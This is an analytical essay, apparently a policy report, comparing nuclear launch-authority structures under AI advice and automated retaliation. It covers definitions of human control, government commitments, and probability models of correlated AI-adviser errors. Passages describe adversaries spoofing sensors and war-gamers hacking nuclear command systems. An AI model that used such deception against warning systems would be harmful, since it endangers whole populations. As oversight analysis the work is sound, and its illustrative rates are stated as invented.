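The risk of a wrongful release then depends heavily on how long the system stays armed. Suppose an armed system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each day of falsely detecting an attack. The chance of a wrongful release is about 0.1% over a ten-day crisis and about 67% over 30 years of continuous operation. By most accounts the Soviet Union kept Perimeter switched off except in a crisis, which greatly reduces this risk. But a crisis is also when unusual military activity is most likely to cause a false detection.

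### Untested conditions and deceived sensors

Engineers can test a ship's gun by firing targets at it, but for a nuclear retaliation policy they have to rely on simulations, which contain only what they thought to include. Even after real trials and earlier combat, the Patriot missile system's targeting criteria still matched a friendly Tornado jet returning to base. When an older rule-based system fails, investigators can read the rule that failed, but a machine-learning system may have no such rule to read, as Schwartz and Horowitz point out. Its designers also may not know which unfamiliar inputs will confuse it.

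An enemy can also feed the system false inputs deliberately. It might make a real attack look harmless to prevent retaliation. A third country or a terrorist group might instead make peace look like an attack, so that two of its enemies destroy each other. Disconnecting the system from the internet helps but does not rule this out, since the Stuxnet attack damaged nuclear equipment at Iran's Natanz site, which had no internet connection.

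Perimeter's explosion condition would be fairly hard to fake, because a deceiver would have to imitate the shock, radiation and pressure of a nuclear explosion together. Its silence condition is easier to meet, since a technical fault or a cut cable could be enough. The trigger in Schwartz and Horowitz's scenario is weaker still, because it responds to the deployment of NATO strike aircraft, and a training flight in the wrong place might set it off.

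War games suggest that players would exploit such weaknesses. *Out of the Loop* reports games in which Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) gave some groups of officers, officials and academics a way to hack an opponent's nuclear command system. Many of these groups used it, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of them launched a nuclear attack. The games concerned nuclear command in general, and interference might be more dangerous for an opponent with an automated system.

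### When both sides automate

Two policies that look safe separately can be dangerous together. For example, country A's system might move its missiles out of their bases when B's bombers take off, while B's system sends up its bombers when A's missiles move. Neither rule fires anything, but one false radar report could put both forces on full alert within minutes. Each side's sensors would then detect real preparations by the other. If either country set its firing threshold with only a calm opponent in mind, the other's preparations could meet it.

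A country can test its own rules against a simulated opponent, but the real opponent keeps its rules secret. For this reason, AI Frontiers expects opposing military AI systems to first meet in a live crisis. It makes this point about conventional forces, where the consequences might be less severe and commanders could learn from the first encounter.

Automated release is often compared to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall that wiped about a trillion dollars from American share prices within minutes. According to the regulators' report, prices began to recover after an exchange's safeguard paused trading in an important contract for five seconds. Two hostile nuclear powers have no outside body that can stop both sides at once, though they could agree on limits in advance, or their leaders could telephone each other if they noticed in time.

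### Calling it off

After a mistaken shot, a Patriot crew can put the launchers on standby and the Army can rewrite its rules. Even so, a Patriot shot down the Hornet ten days after the Tornado. Commanders would have no comparable chance to learn from a mistaken launch under a nuclear policy, because nobody can recall a missile in flight and the other side may retaliate within minutes.

An official can disarm the system before its conditions are met only if his message reaches it, and Perimeter was designed for a situation in which communications have failed. Suppose one nuclear weapon explodes by accident, the communication links fail, and a surviving minister agrees to a ceasefire by some other route. A fully automatic system would count the lack of a message from him toward its conditions for firing.

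A government could make the arming expire after, say, twelve hours unless an official renews it. This would stop a forgotten system from firing weeks later. But an enemy that had killed the officials could wait for the arming to expire before launching its nuclear strike, so the time limit would weaken the protection against decapitation. Officers in a bunker would be more flexible, because they could try another radio or wait another hour before launching.

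## What "human control" requires under each structure

An official who arms an automatic retaliation policy for twelve hours has made a decision, so his government could claim that a human controls its nuclear weapons. A critic could reply that nobody controls them once the official has left the room. Governments that promise human control rarely explain what the human has to do, or when, so their promises don't settle the argument.

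### In, on and out of the loop

A person is in the loop if a weapon can't attack until that person has chosen or approved the target. A person on the loop can stop an attack that the weapon would otherwise carry out by itself. If people have no part after they switch the weapon on, they are out of the loop.

One weapon can fit more than one description. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop. But Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which Anduril's chief executive said the operator must still approve each attack. Because the drone can carry out a whole attack alone, the operator is in the loop by human choice rather than technical necessity.

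These terms also leave out what the person knows and how long he has to think. The Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado in 2003 were in the loop, but they could do little to check the computer's classification.

### Meaningful human control

Advocates of limits on autonomous weapons often ask for "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, gave the phrase a philosophical definition with two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. For example, it should behave differently if the target turns out to be a hospital. The second, tracing, requires that the system's actions lead back to at least one person who designed or used it, understands what it can do, and recognises their own responsibility for the result.

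Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. A crew who understand their ship's automatic gun and switch it on only when missiles threaten them at sea could satisfy both. The Patriot crew approved their shot but arguably satisfied neither, because the computer's broad criteria did not track the obvious reason to spare a friendly aircraft, and the crew didn't understand how it had classified the Tornado. A president who accepts an AI recommendation in two minutes may be in a similar position, because although the order can be traced to him, he may know almost nothing about how the system reached its answer.

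Both conditions are matters of degree, so they are hard to write into a rule. A weapons inspector could far more easily check whether a launch button exists than whether a president understands his adviser.

### Directive 3000.09 and the changes of 2026

American policy on conventional weapons refers to judgement rather than control. Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise or operate such weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, according to the department's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

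The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop. The Arms Control Association traces the definition of that phrase to the Department of Defense in 2012. However, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, states that the phrase never appeared in Pentagon policy. The 2012 version required senior officials to review proposals for autonomous weapons rigorously unless an exemption applied. Human Rights Watch (2023) found similar shortcomings in the new version. It urged the Pentagon to limit its use of waivers and noted that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has taken an active part in drone strikes.

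Nobody has formally defined "appropriate levels". In 2016 American diplomats at the United Nations described the vagueness as deliberate, because the right amount of judgement depends on the circumstances. This is reasonable, since firing at a missile over open sea takes less judgement than hunting vehicles in a town, but the vagueness also means that an officer can't tell from the directive alone whether he has exercised enough judgement.

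In a June 2026 memorandum, the president ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. The deadline passed in September, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force.

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The doctrine says that a human initiates actions in current systems, and describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. The doctrine also says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but did not explain which decisions are critical.

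### What governments have promised about nuclear weapons

Nuclear promises go further than Directive 3000.09, but they cover different steps. The Arms Control Association has collected the main texts:

| Statement | Key words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, August 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Steps before and after the decision |
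| United States and China, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| Section 1638 of the US defense act for 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Steps after the decision |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | Steps before and after the decision |
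| Russia, 2026 (unofficial machine translation) | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" | "The field of nuclear weapons" |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions, without saying which |

The 2022 formula covers the analysts who interpret satellite data and the crews who launch, and it assumes that a person makes the decision in between. The clause in section 1638 applies only after the president has decided, so an AI system could write his entire briefing without breaching it.

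The American wording may have loosened slightly. In 2022 the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The May 2026 version omits those words, so a single person somewhere in the process might be enough to satisfy it. The Arms Control Association treats the new text as a reaffirmation of the old policy, and its drafters probably intended it as one.

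A British strategy of June 2022 promises "human political control" at all times. The word "political" matters for distributed release, because a submarine captain whose letter of last resort leaves the choice to him is human but not a politician.

Su, Wan and colleagues found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) that no state had fully explained which actions are critical to informing or executing a nuclear decision. They also judged that Russia and India had not taken a clear official position on AI and nuclear weapons. Both countries' 2026 statements partly fill that gap, but neither defines its terms.

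In a December 2024 comment to the United Nations, Russia accepted human control of AI-equipped weapons as an important constraint and held that the human who decides to use force is responsible. But it opposed putting phrases other countries use, such as "meaningful human control", into international agreements because international law does not clearly define them.

The objection has some merit. If one state thought "meaningful" control meant approving each target and another thought it meant having an off switch, each could accuse the other of cheating. But negotiators can define terms in the agreement itself, and a state that won't discuss a phrase until it is defined helps prevent it from being defined. Russia's own promise of a "decisive role" for human judgement is no more precise. Su and colleagues report that some analysts suspect Russia of wanting to keep its freedom to seek a military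 advantage.

### A narrow rule and a broad one

Two rules summarize these promises. The narrow rule requires a human to make the decision to use a nuclear weapon. The broad rule also requires humans to control every action critical to informing that decision and carrying it out.

| Structure | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sole authority | Met, even if the executive simply approves an AI recommendation | Met only if people check the warning and the options before he relies on them |
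| Council | Met, even if every member relies on the same AI summary | Met only if people check the summary as well |
| Distributed release | Met by any authorised holder, including a predelegated officer | Hard to meet if a holder is cut off and only software can inform him |
| Automated release | Not met, unless arming the policy counts as the decision | Not met, because a machine judges the evidence and releases the weapon |

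Suppose a president has four minutes left to decide. An AI system reports a 97% chance that an attack is under way and recommends the second of three strikes, and he agrees. He has satisfied the narrow rule, although he only consented to the machine's judgement. He could have refused, but people sometimes follow wrong advice that they are free to reject. The narrow rule also doesn't cover which options the system offers him. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that an algorithm may give leaders under pressure a menu of options that neglects more creative solutions.

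An officer with predelegated authority also satisfies the requirement for human control. An admiral who has lost contact with the capital, and whose software indicates that the capital has been destroyed, makes a human decision if he fires. If he has passed the same authority to ten subordinates, any of the eleven can make that decision. Presidents Biden and Xi were addressing the fear of machines that launch by themselves, so their statement understandably doesn't specify which human should decide. But a citizen who hears "human control" probably imagines the president making the decision.

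The broad rule protects the evidence as well as the decision. But a government could stretch the word "control" to cover an officer who only reads the machine's score aloud. Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, warns that fast AI systems could turn operators into mere observers. If so, even a fully staffed warning centre could lose human control.

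A company outside the chain of command can also influence what the leader sees. In early 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic clashed over restrictions on the military use of Anthropic's model Claude, including in fully autonomous weapons. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) uses the dispute to argue that a supplier's updates and refusals can shape a person's options even when the state keeps that person in the loop. The argument is conceptual, and Wei and Shu tested no system, but it suggests checking under the broad rule whether officials can refuse an update or return to an earlier version.

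### Does arming a policy count as a decision?

Automated release satisfies the narrow rule only if a person can make the decision long before its consequences. S. Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, explores how that might work in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*. She borrows from medicine, where patients can write an advance care directive stating which treatments they refuse if they can no longer speak for themselves. Her "advance control directive" would govern an autonomous system while it acts too fast, or too far away, for anyone to intervene.

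Before deploying the system, a commander would work through simulated missions with lawyers, engineers and other specialists. They would slow down fast actions and speed up slow ones so that people could follow each choice. The commander would then authorise a document that describes the system's limits, the permitted missions, the acceptable risks, who is responsible for each function and what records the system must keep. He would be morally responsible only if he was free to refuse, knew enough to foresee the consequences and was capable of judging them. He would not meet those conditions if somebody withheld facts to get his approval.

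Devitt acknowledges a weakness in her model. Research has largely failed to link advance care directives to better outcomes, partly because patients' conditions change in ways that neither they nor their doctors planned for. She expects planning for war to be at least as hard. She doesn't endorse any particular weapon, and her less controversial examples include robots that search tunnels for trapped miners. She also describes the stricter view of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants people to supervise autonomous weapons effectively and be able to switch them off in time, and wants a ban on those that target people. On that view, a document signed in advance could not replace the ability to intervene.

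The medical comparison supports predelegation better than it supports automation. When a patient can't speak, a doctor or relative reads the advance directive and judges whether it fits the situation. Britain's letters of last resort work in much the same way, with the submarine captain in the doctor's place. Under automated release, nobody makes that judgement, and the system applies the instructions whether or not their author would have recognised the situation.

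An official who understands a policy can meet the tracing condition by arming it. The tracking condition is harder to meet, because the system can respond only to the reasons its designers built in. For a ship's gun that the crew switch on for an hour, those may be all the reasons that matter. A nuclear retaliation policy would also have to recognise a ceasefire, an accidental explosion or a deception by a third country.

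A 2024 United Nations report, summarised by Su and colleagues, lists abilities that states think human operators of autonomous weapons need, including limiting the targets, area and duration of an attack, changing the mission, and interrupting or deactivating the system. An advance directive could set the limits. But nobody can be sure of being able to interrupt a system that exists to retaliate after its owners have lost contact with it. Arming in advance is therefore a plausible form of human control when the task is narrow, the period is short and the off switch works, but a poor one for nuclear retaliation.

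### Who answers for a wrongful release?

A person can order a wrongful release without being to blame for it, because the law of war judges a commander's choices partly by what a reasonable commander would have done in the same position. If every sensor indicates an attack because someone let false data into the system, the person who orders retaliation may have acted reasonably, and the person who let the data in did not operate a weapon.

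Under sole authority, one executive gives the order and is formally responsible for it. But the executive can say that he had only ten minutes to decide and that his advisers vouched for the system. If that is true, much of the moral blame belongs to the people who tested the system badly or presented a doubtful score as fact. They can in turn blame the executive, because none of them chose to use a weapon.

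A council divides responsibility among its members. Each can say that the others agreed, or that everyone read the same summary. Under majority rule, a member who voted against the launch deserves different treatment from those who voted for it, but only a record of the vote would show how each member voted. The record should include the evidence each member saw, because a minister who ignored a warning about the radar data is more to blame than one who never received it.

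Under distributed release, the officer who fires is accountable first, followed by the leader who delegated the authority and set its conditions. The *Vincennes* case shows that this accountability may be weak in practice. The Navy's investigation cleared Captain Rogers, who gave the order to fire, so he bore no formal blame for the 290 deaths. The United States still agreed in 1996 to compensate the families of the Iranian victims, without accepting legal liability.

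A person can also be unfairly blamed for a system he barely controlled. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone in this position. An officer who has 20 seconds to approve each target is an obvious candidate. Punishing him would satisfy a demand for accountability but would not improve the list of targets.

Under automated release, nobody gives an order at the moment of attack. Responsibility could fall on the official who armed the policy, the people who wrote its conditions, the engineers, or anyone who could have disarmed it and did not. If the policy has been armed for years, some of these people may have left office or died. An advance control directive would at least name the people responsible beforehand.

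Approval can also go out of date during a single attack. In an example from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation it spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. If the drones then search for individual tanks and their strikes violate the law of war, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the attack on the formation is responsible for those strikes.

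After a nuclear exchange, there may be no court able to determine who was responsible. Assigning responsibility is more useful beforehand, because an official who knows he will have to answer for a system has a reason to demand better tests before he accepts it.

### Is a simple rule worth having?

In the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026), its director, Kimball, calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient". Nuclear-armed states have not agreed on definitions or on any way to hold one another to account. Su and colleagues cite experts who think that, without supporting benchmarks and rules, commitments to keep a human in the loop offer "little more than an illusion of safety".

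Saltini points out that there is no simple way to verify that a state is keeping its promise of human control. A foreign inspector might see officers at every desk during an exercise and still not know whether the software could launch without them. Even if the inspector examined the code, the state could change it later.

Some officials from states without nuclear weapons object for a different reason. They fear that promising to leave the decision to humans could make human use of nuclear weapons seem legitimate. The United States included such a promise in the first version of its 2023 declaration on military AI, but removed it when it sought other countries' support.

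The best argument for a simple rule is that governments can accept it. Seven nuclear-armed states have already endorsed some version, including India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Governments can make the promise without revealing how their warning systems work. The rule also gives a general or an engineer grounds to object if a minister asks for an automatic launch system.

The narrow rule is useful for that last purpose, but it does almost nothing to improve a bad decision by a president, a council or a submarine captain. Requiring that the human decide after seeing evidence of the attack, and be free to refuse, would close the loophole for policies armed in advance. States could add this requirement without agreeing on what makes control meaningful. North Korea, whose law promises automatic retaliation, would probably reject it, but the other states could still adopt it.

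### Safeguards that go beyond the rule

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for security agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. He also wants military officials to report regularly on their use of AI in nuclear operations, independent auditors to check that use, and governments to move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

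Wei and Shu describe four properties that the software should have. Users can reject its output without disrupting the rest of their work. They can see which model, data and rules produced the output. Ambiguous or very serious cases go automatically to a higher level. And the output can never trigger an attack by itself.

Su and colleagues suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapons as an achievable first step. They think the ban might have to cover any autonomous vehicle that could carry either nuclear or conventional weapons, because a state could otherwise evade it by calling its vehicles conventional. That would make the ban harder to agree on, since armed forces want such vehicles for conventional warfare. Su and colleagues also propose stricter testing, shutdown mechanisms and rules of conduct inspired by the 1972 Soviet-American agreement on incidents at sea.

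The value of each measure depends on the release structure. A firebreak matters most where software might launch a weapon, and adds little where a president already has to approve the launch. That president needs a second source of information, independent of the AI system, and enough time to consult it. Moving away from prompt retaliation would give a president that time, and would give a council more time too.

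An isolated commander is harder to protect, because a rule that sends difficult cases to a higher level is useless if he can't reach anyone. Software that shows how old its data are and which sensors support its conclusion would help him more, as would a clear instruction not to fire unless he can confirm an attack. That instruction would also prevent some warranted retaliation, so his government would have to decide beforehand whether it fears firing by mistake more than failing to retaliate.

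An auditor would need access to some of a state's most secret systems, which foreign inspectors are unlikely to get. A national inspector with security clearance could test whether officers can overrule the software in practice, then report privately to the legislature, but other governments would have to trust the result.

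## One false alarm under four structures: a worked comparison

The damage that a flaw in a state's warning software could do depends partly on who has to agree before a launch. Simple arithmetic gives a rough comparison of the four structures. The rates used here are invented for illustration unless they are attributed to a named study, because nobody has measured how often leaders misjudge a nuclear warning.

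### Three officials judge one warning

The arithmetic comes from *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985; journal version 1986), an economics paper that compares organisations in which fallible people accept or reject projects. In the paper's terms, a project in a hierarchy goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in a polyarchy one unit's approval is enough. A unanimous council is a hierarchy in this sense, and distributed release is a polyarchy. Launching on a false alarm corresponds to accepting a bad project, and failing to answer a real attack corresponds to rejecting a good one.

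Let $q$ be the chance that one person wrongly orders release on a false alarm, and $r$ the chance that one person refuses a warranted release. Suppose for now that $n$ officials judge independently. A unanimous council launches on a false alarm only if all $n$ make the same mistake, which has a chance of $q^n$. Under distributed release, the state avoids a wrongful launch only if all $n$ holders get it right. With $q$ at 5%, $r$ at 10% and three officials, the results are:

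| Structure | Wrongful release | Failed release |
|---|---|---|
| Sole authority | $q$ = 5% | $r$ = 10% |
| Unanimous council | $q^n$ = 0.0125% | $1-(1-r)^n$ = 27.1% |
| Any holder may release | $1-(1-q)^n$ = 14.3% | $r^n$ = 0.1% |

The unanimous council launches on one false alarm in 8,000, compared with one in 20 for the sole executive, but it fails to answer more than a quarter of real attacks. Distributed release almost always answers a real attack, but it launches on one false alarm in seven.

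A council that needs only two of its three votes is less prone to both errors than sole authority. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) gives the formula for any required number of votes. For two out of three, the chance of wrongful release is $3q^2(1-q)+q^3$, or 0.7%, and the chance of failed release is 2.8%. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) cites earlier work showing that such intermediate forms can reach trade-offs that neither extreme can, though they require consulting more people.

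The choice between the extremes depends on how often warnings are real and how bad each error is. With two officials, requiring both votes and requiring only one lead to different outcomes only when the officials disagree, which at the rates above happens on 9.5% of false alarms and 18% of real attacks. If one warning in 1,000 is real, a disagreement is about 530 times as likely to concern a false alarm as an attack. Letting one vote suffice would then make sense only if a failed release were more than 530 times as bad as a wrongful one. If half the warnings are real, as they might be in the middle of a nuclear war, a disagreement is about twice as likely to concern an attack, so a rule that suits peacetime may be a poor one in war.

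### Adding an adviser that can mislead everyone

All of these figures assume that the officials err separately. Now give them a shared AI adviser, and let $c$ be the chance that on a given false alarm it misleads all of them at once. If $x$ is a structure's earlier chance of wrongful release, the new chance is

$$c + (1-c)x.$$

With $c$ at 2%, wrongful release rises from 5% to 6.9% under sole authority, from 0.0125% to 2.0% for the unanimous council, and from 14.3% to 16.0% under distributed release. The council goes from being 400 times less likely than the sole executive to release wrongly to about 3.4 times less likely. Adding members hardly helps, because even a council of a hundred would launch on at least 2% of false alarms.

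The adviser would be wrong more than 2% of the time, since $c$ counts only the cases where it is wrong and also convinces everyone. For example, it might mistake one false alarm in ten for an attack and persuade the whole council in a fifth of those cases. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) models organisations of people and AI agents in a similar way. With some probability, its agents all share a single outcome, right or wrong, and otherwise they err independently.

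A good adviser would also reduce the officials' own mistakes, which the formula holds constant. Under sole authority, the adviser offsets the risk it adds if it cuts the executive's own error rate from 5% to about 3%. Under distributed release, a cut to about 4.4% is enough. No cut is enough for the unanimous council, because the 2% risk of misleading everyone is already 160 times the council's original error rate. When the alarm is false, an adviser good enough to help a president could therefore make a council more dangerous.

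The council might still accept it to reduce failed releases, although shared error can also cause them. If the adviser also has a 2% chance of convincing everyone that a real attack is a false alarm, failed release rises from 27.1% to 28.6% for the council and from 0.1% to 2.1% under distributed release. Shared error does the most damage in structures that rely on several people not making the same mistake.

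### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

A state could try to reduce $c$ by giving each official a different AI model, but this helps less if models from different companies fail on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. In another set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even those with different designs from different companies. Replacing weak models with strong ones may therefore make their remaining errors more alike.

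Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a vote. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human readers had chosen. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula converts a panel of $k$ models with average correlation $\phi$ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

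$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}.$$

For Kohli's panel this gives 2.2 votes. Three ministers with three such models would have about 1.7. Adding more models with this correlation could not raise the figure above 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for any panel whose errors remain positively correlated.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independent errors would imply. Some of these items were ambiguous to people too, but differences in difficulty, measured by human disagreement, explained little of the shortfall.

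The closest match to a release decision is a set of accept-or-reject tests. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. They assumed that each vote reflects an underlying score and estimated how strongly those scores correlate. The correlation was about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. For repeated answers from one model, the median was 1.00, so asking the same model three times and taking the majority brought almost no improvement.

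Li and Hai's formula can replace $c$ with a measured correlation. Suppose three ministers each follow a different model, each model wrongly recommends release on 5% of false alarms, and the correlation is 0.6. All three models then recommend release on about 0.8% of false alarms. That is about 60 times the rate for independent models, but less than a sixth of the rate for a single model. Using separate models therefore helps, but a government that multiplied their error rates together would greatly overestimate its safety.

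Forecasting is another task in which several models could lean the same way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared probability estimates from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three tended to overestimate the chance that something would happen. The correlation probably overstates how alike the models are, since two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors because the outcomes were the same for both. Spiro found no sign that the models' biases had spread to human forecasters, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated.

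None of these tasks involved missile warnings, and the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues partly conflicts with these results. Models in that benchmark often changed their own answers, and the most escalatory models were among the least consistent. The results may differ because Li and Hai's items had correct answers, as does the question of whether missiles are in flight, while Jensen and colleagues asked what a state should do. A second run may therefore repeat the first run's factual error but recommend a different response.

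Unanimous AI advice could easily reassure a council too much. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that a panel that is unanimously wrong looks exactly like one that is unanimously right. Disagreement can be healthy. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two will dissent in about 61% of cases. Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a divided vote if models' errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones.

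### Automated release over a hundred alarms

An armed machine has no $q$ or $r$ of its own, but it does have a false-trigger rate. Let $f$ be the chance that a false alarm meets its release conditions. Over $N$ independent alarms, the chance of at least one wrongful release is

$$1-(1-f)^N.$$

If $f$ is 0.1% and $N$ is 100, the result is 9.5%. Setting that beside the sole executive's 5% would be a mistake, because one figure covers a hundred alarms and the other covers one. Over the same hundred alarms, the comparison looks like this:

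| Structure | Without a shared adviser | With a shared adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Sole authority | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Unanimous council of three | 1.2% | 86.9% |
| Any of three holders | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| Automated release | 9.5% | Depends on whether the adviser sets off the trigger |

The machine looks much safer than a president only because the example assumes its error rate is 50 times lower, and nothing in the model justifies that assumption. If the release conditions relied on the same software that misleads the council on 2% of false alarms, $f$ would be at least 2%. The machine's risk across 100 alarms would then be at least 86.7%, almost the same as the council's risk with the shared adviser.

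The near-certainties in the table also depend on all hundred alarms reaching the people who decide, but in the known American false alarms, the warning staff stopped the errors first. No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch, but this doesn't prove that leaders are reliable. If five such alarms had reached a leader with a 5% error rate, there would have been a 77% chance of no launch.

The rate $f$ also leaves out real attacks that the machine misses, and designers who lower $f$ by requiring stronger evidence make such misses more likely.

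### Leaders who cannot act

Decapitation raises the chance of failed release from $r$ to $d+(1-d)r$, where $d$ is the chance that an attack kills a sole leader or cuts him off before he can act and that no successor takes over in time. If $d$ is 20%, the chance of failed release is 28%.

For several officials, it matters whether they face separate dangers or share one. Assume that each has the same 20% chance of being unable to act, and that nobody has a deputy:

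| Structure | Failed release if the dangers are separate | Failed release if one attack disables everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Sole authority | 28% | 28% |
| Unanimous council of three | 62.7% | 41.7% |
| Any of three holders | 2.2% | 20.1% |

Distributed release is very hard to defeat when the holders are dispersed, but it loses most of that advantage if they are all in one bunker. Dispersing the members of a unanimous council makes it easier to defeat, unless deputies can vote or a majority is enough.

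An armed machine does not need a living leader, so $d$ no longer matters after arming. If the leaders die before anyone arms it, the problem is the same as before.

### Ten minutes with an ambiguous warning

Suppose satellites report five missiles heading for the capital. The cause is sunlight on clouds, but nobody knows that yet. The government has ten minutes to launch before the missiles could land. Its AI adviser puts the chance of an attack at 90%, and radar can confirm or rule out the attack at minute seven.

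Under sole authority, an aide reaches the president and reads him the summary by minute three. If he orders a strike at once, the crews receive the order at minute four and land-based missiles could leave at minute six, one minute before the radars find nothing. If he waits, he can see the radar result and still have three minutes left. The most useful line in the summary would therefore be that the radar result is due in four minutes.

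A council needs four minutes to assemble by telephone and one for the briefing. Sah and Stiglitz (1988) note that if each member needs a minute to explain a view, three people need three minutes on a shared line but six if they talk in pairs. The ministers would still be talking on a shared line when the radar result arrives, and would finish at minute eight. If they talked in pairs, they would pass the deadline without deciding, which would be harmless in this false alarm but would mean a failed release in a real attack. The formula $q^n$ leaves out the effect of delay, which gives a council better evidence but less time.

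Under distributed release, three regional commanders receive the same warning. An unrelated cable fault cuts one of them off from the capital. His instructions allow him to fire if an attack has begun and he cannot reach the government, and he takes the silence as confirmation of an attack. He gives the order at minute three. The other two commanders wait for the radars and correctly judge the warning to be false, but they have no way to stop him. At minute seven the capital learns that the warning was false but cannot reach him to say so.

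With automated release, the outcome depends on a condition that officials wrote months earlier. If a confident satellite report is enough, the system launches the missiles before anybody can question the 90% figure. If the system also requires radar confirmation, it doesn't fire. If it waits for a nuclear explosion, half an hour passes without one and it doesn't fire.

| | Sole authority | Unanimous council | Distributed release | Automated release |
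|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes, once someone reaches the leader | Slowest, since every member must join and agree | Fast, with no need to contact the capital | Seconds after the conditions are met |
| Wrongful release per false alarm, with a shared adviser | 6.9% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 0.1% by assumption; at least 2% if the adviser's error meets the conditions |
| Failed release, leaders alive and adviser harmless | 10% | 27.1% | 0.1% | Depends on how much evidence the conditions demand |
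| Where the adviser has influence | The assessment and options that one person sees | The summary that every member sees | Each holder's local picture, often without a second source | The conditions before arming, and the classification afterwards |
| Chance to call it off (before launch only) | A new order must reach the crews | Any member can refuse before the vote; afterwards a new order must reach the crews | The capital must reach the holder or his crews | Someone must disarm the system before its conditions are met |

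### Deference, learning, deterrence and misuse

The council's figures assume that members decide independently. *Recursive Organization Improvement* allows for a chance that one reviewer copies another, and a small amount of copying makes review much less reliable. If the chairman votes first and each of the other two members has a 50% chance of copying him, the council's wrongful release rises from 0.0125% to 1.4%, even without an AI adviser. Advice from several AI systems could add to the pressure to conform. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that majority advice can dominate people's decisions when they want to conform.

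People also learn, so $q$ and $r$ would change from one alarm to the next. After a false alarm, engineers may repair the fault, or officers may become so used to errors that they dismiss a real attack. The structure can also change how carefully people judge. When Sah and Stiglitz let decision-makers choose their own standards, those in a polyarchy became stricter than those in a hierarchy, because nobody would recheck what they approved. Council members might relax their standards because two colleagues also have to agree. If that doubled $q$ to 10% and halved $r$ to 5%, the council's wrongful release would rise eightfold to 0.1%, while its failed release would fall to 14.3%. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) cites a test of Sah and Stiglitz's predictions on mutual funds, but there is no comparable record of launch decisions.

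The model treats the number of real attacks as fixed, but deterrence could change it. An enemy who believes that a council will fail to retaliate 27% of the time might be more willing to strike, or might still be deterred by a 73% chance of nuclear retaliation. The effect depends on what the enemy believes, and the enemy may know less about the voting rule than the council's ministers do.

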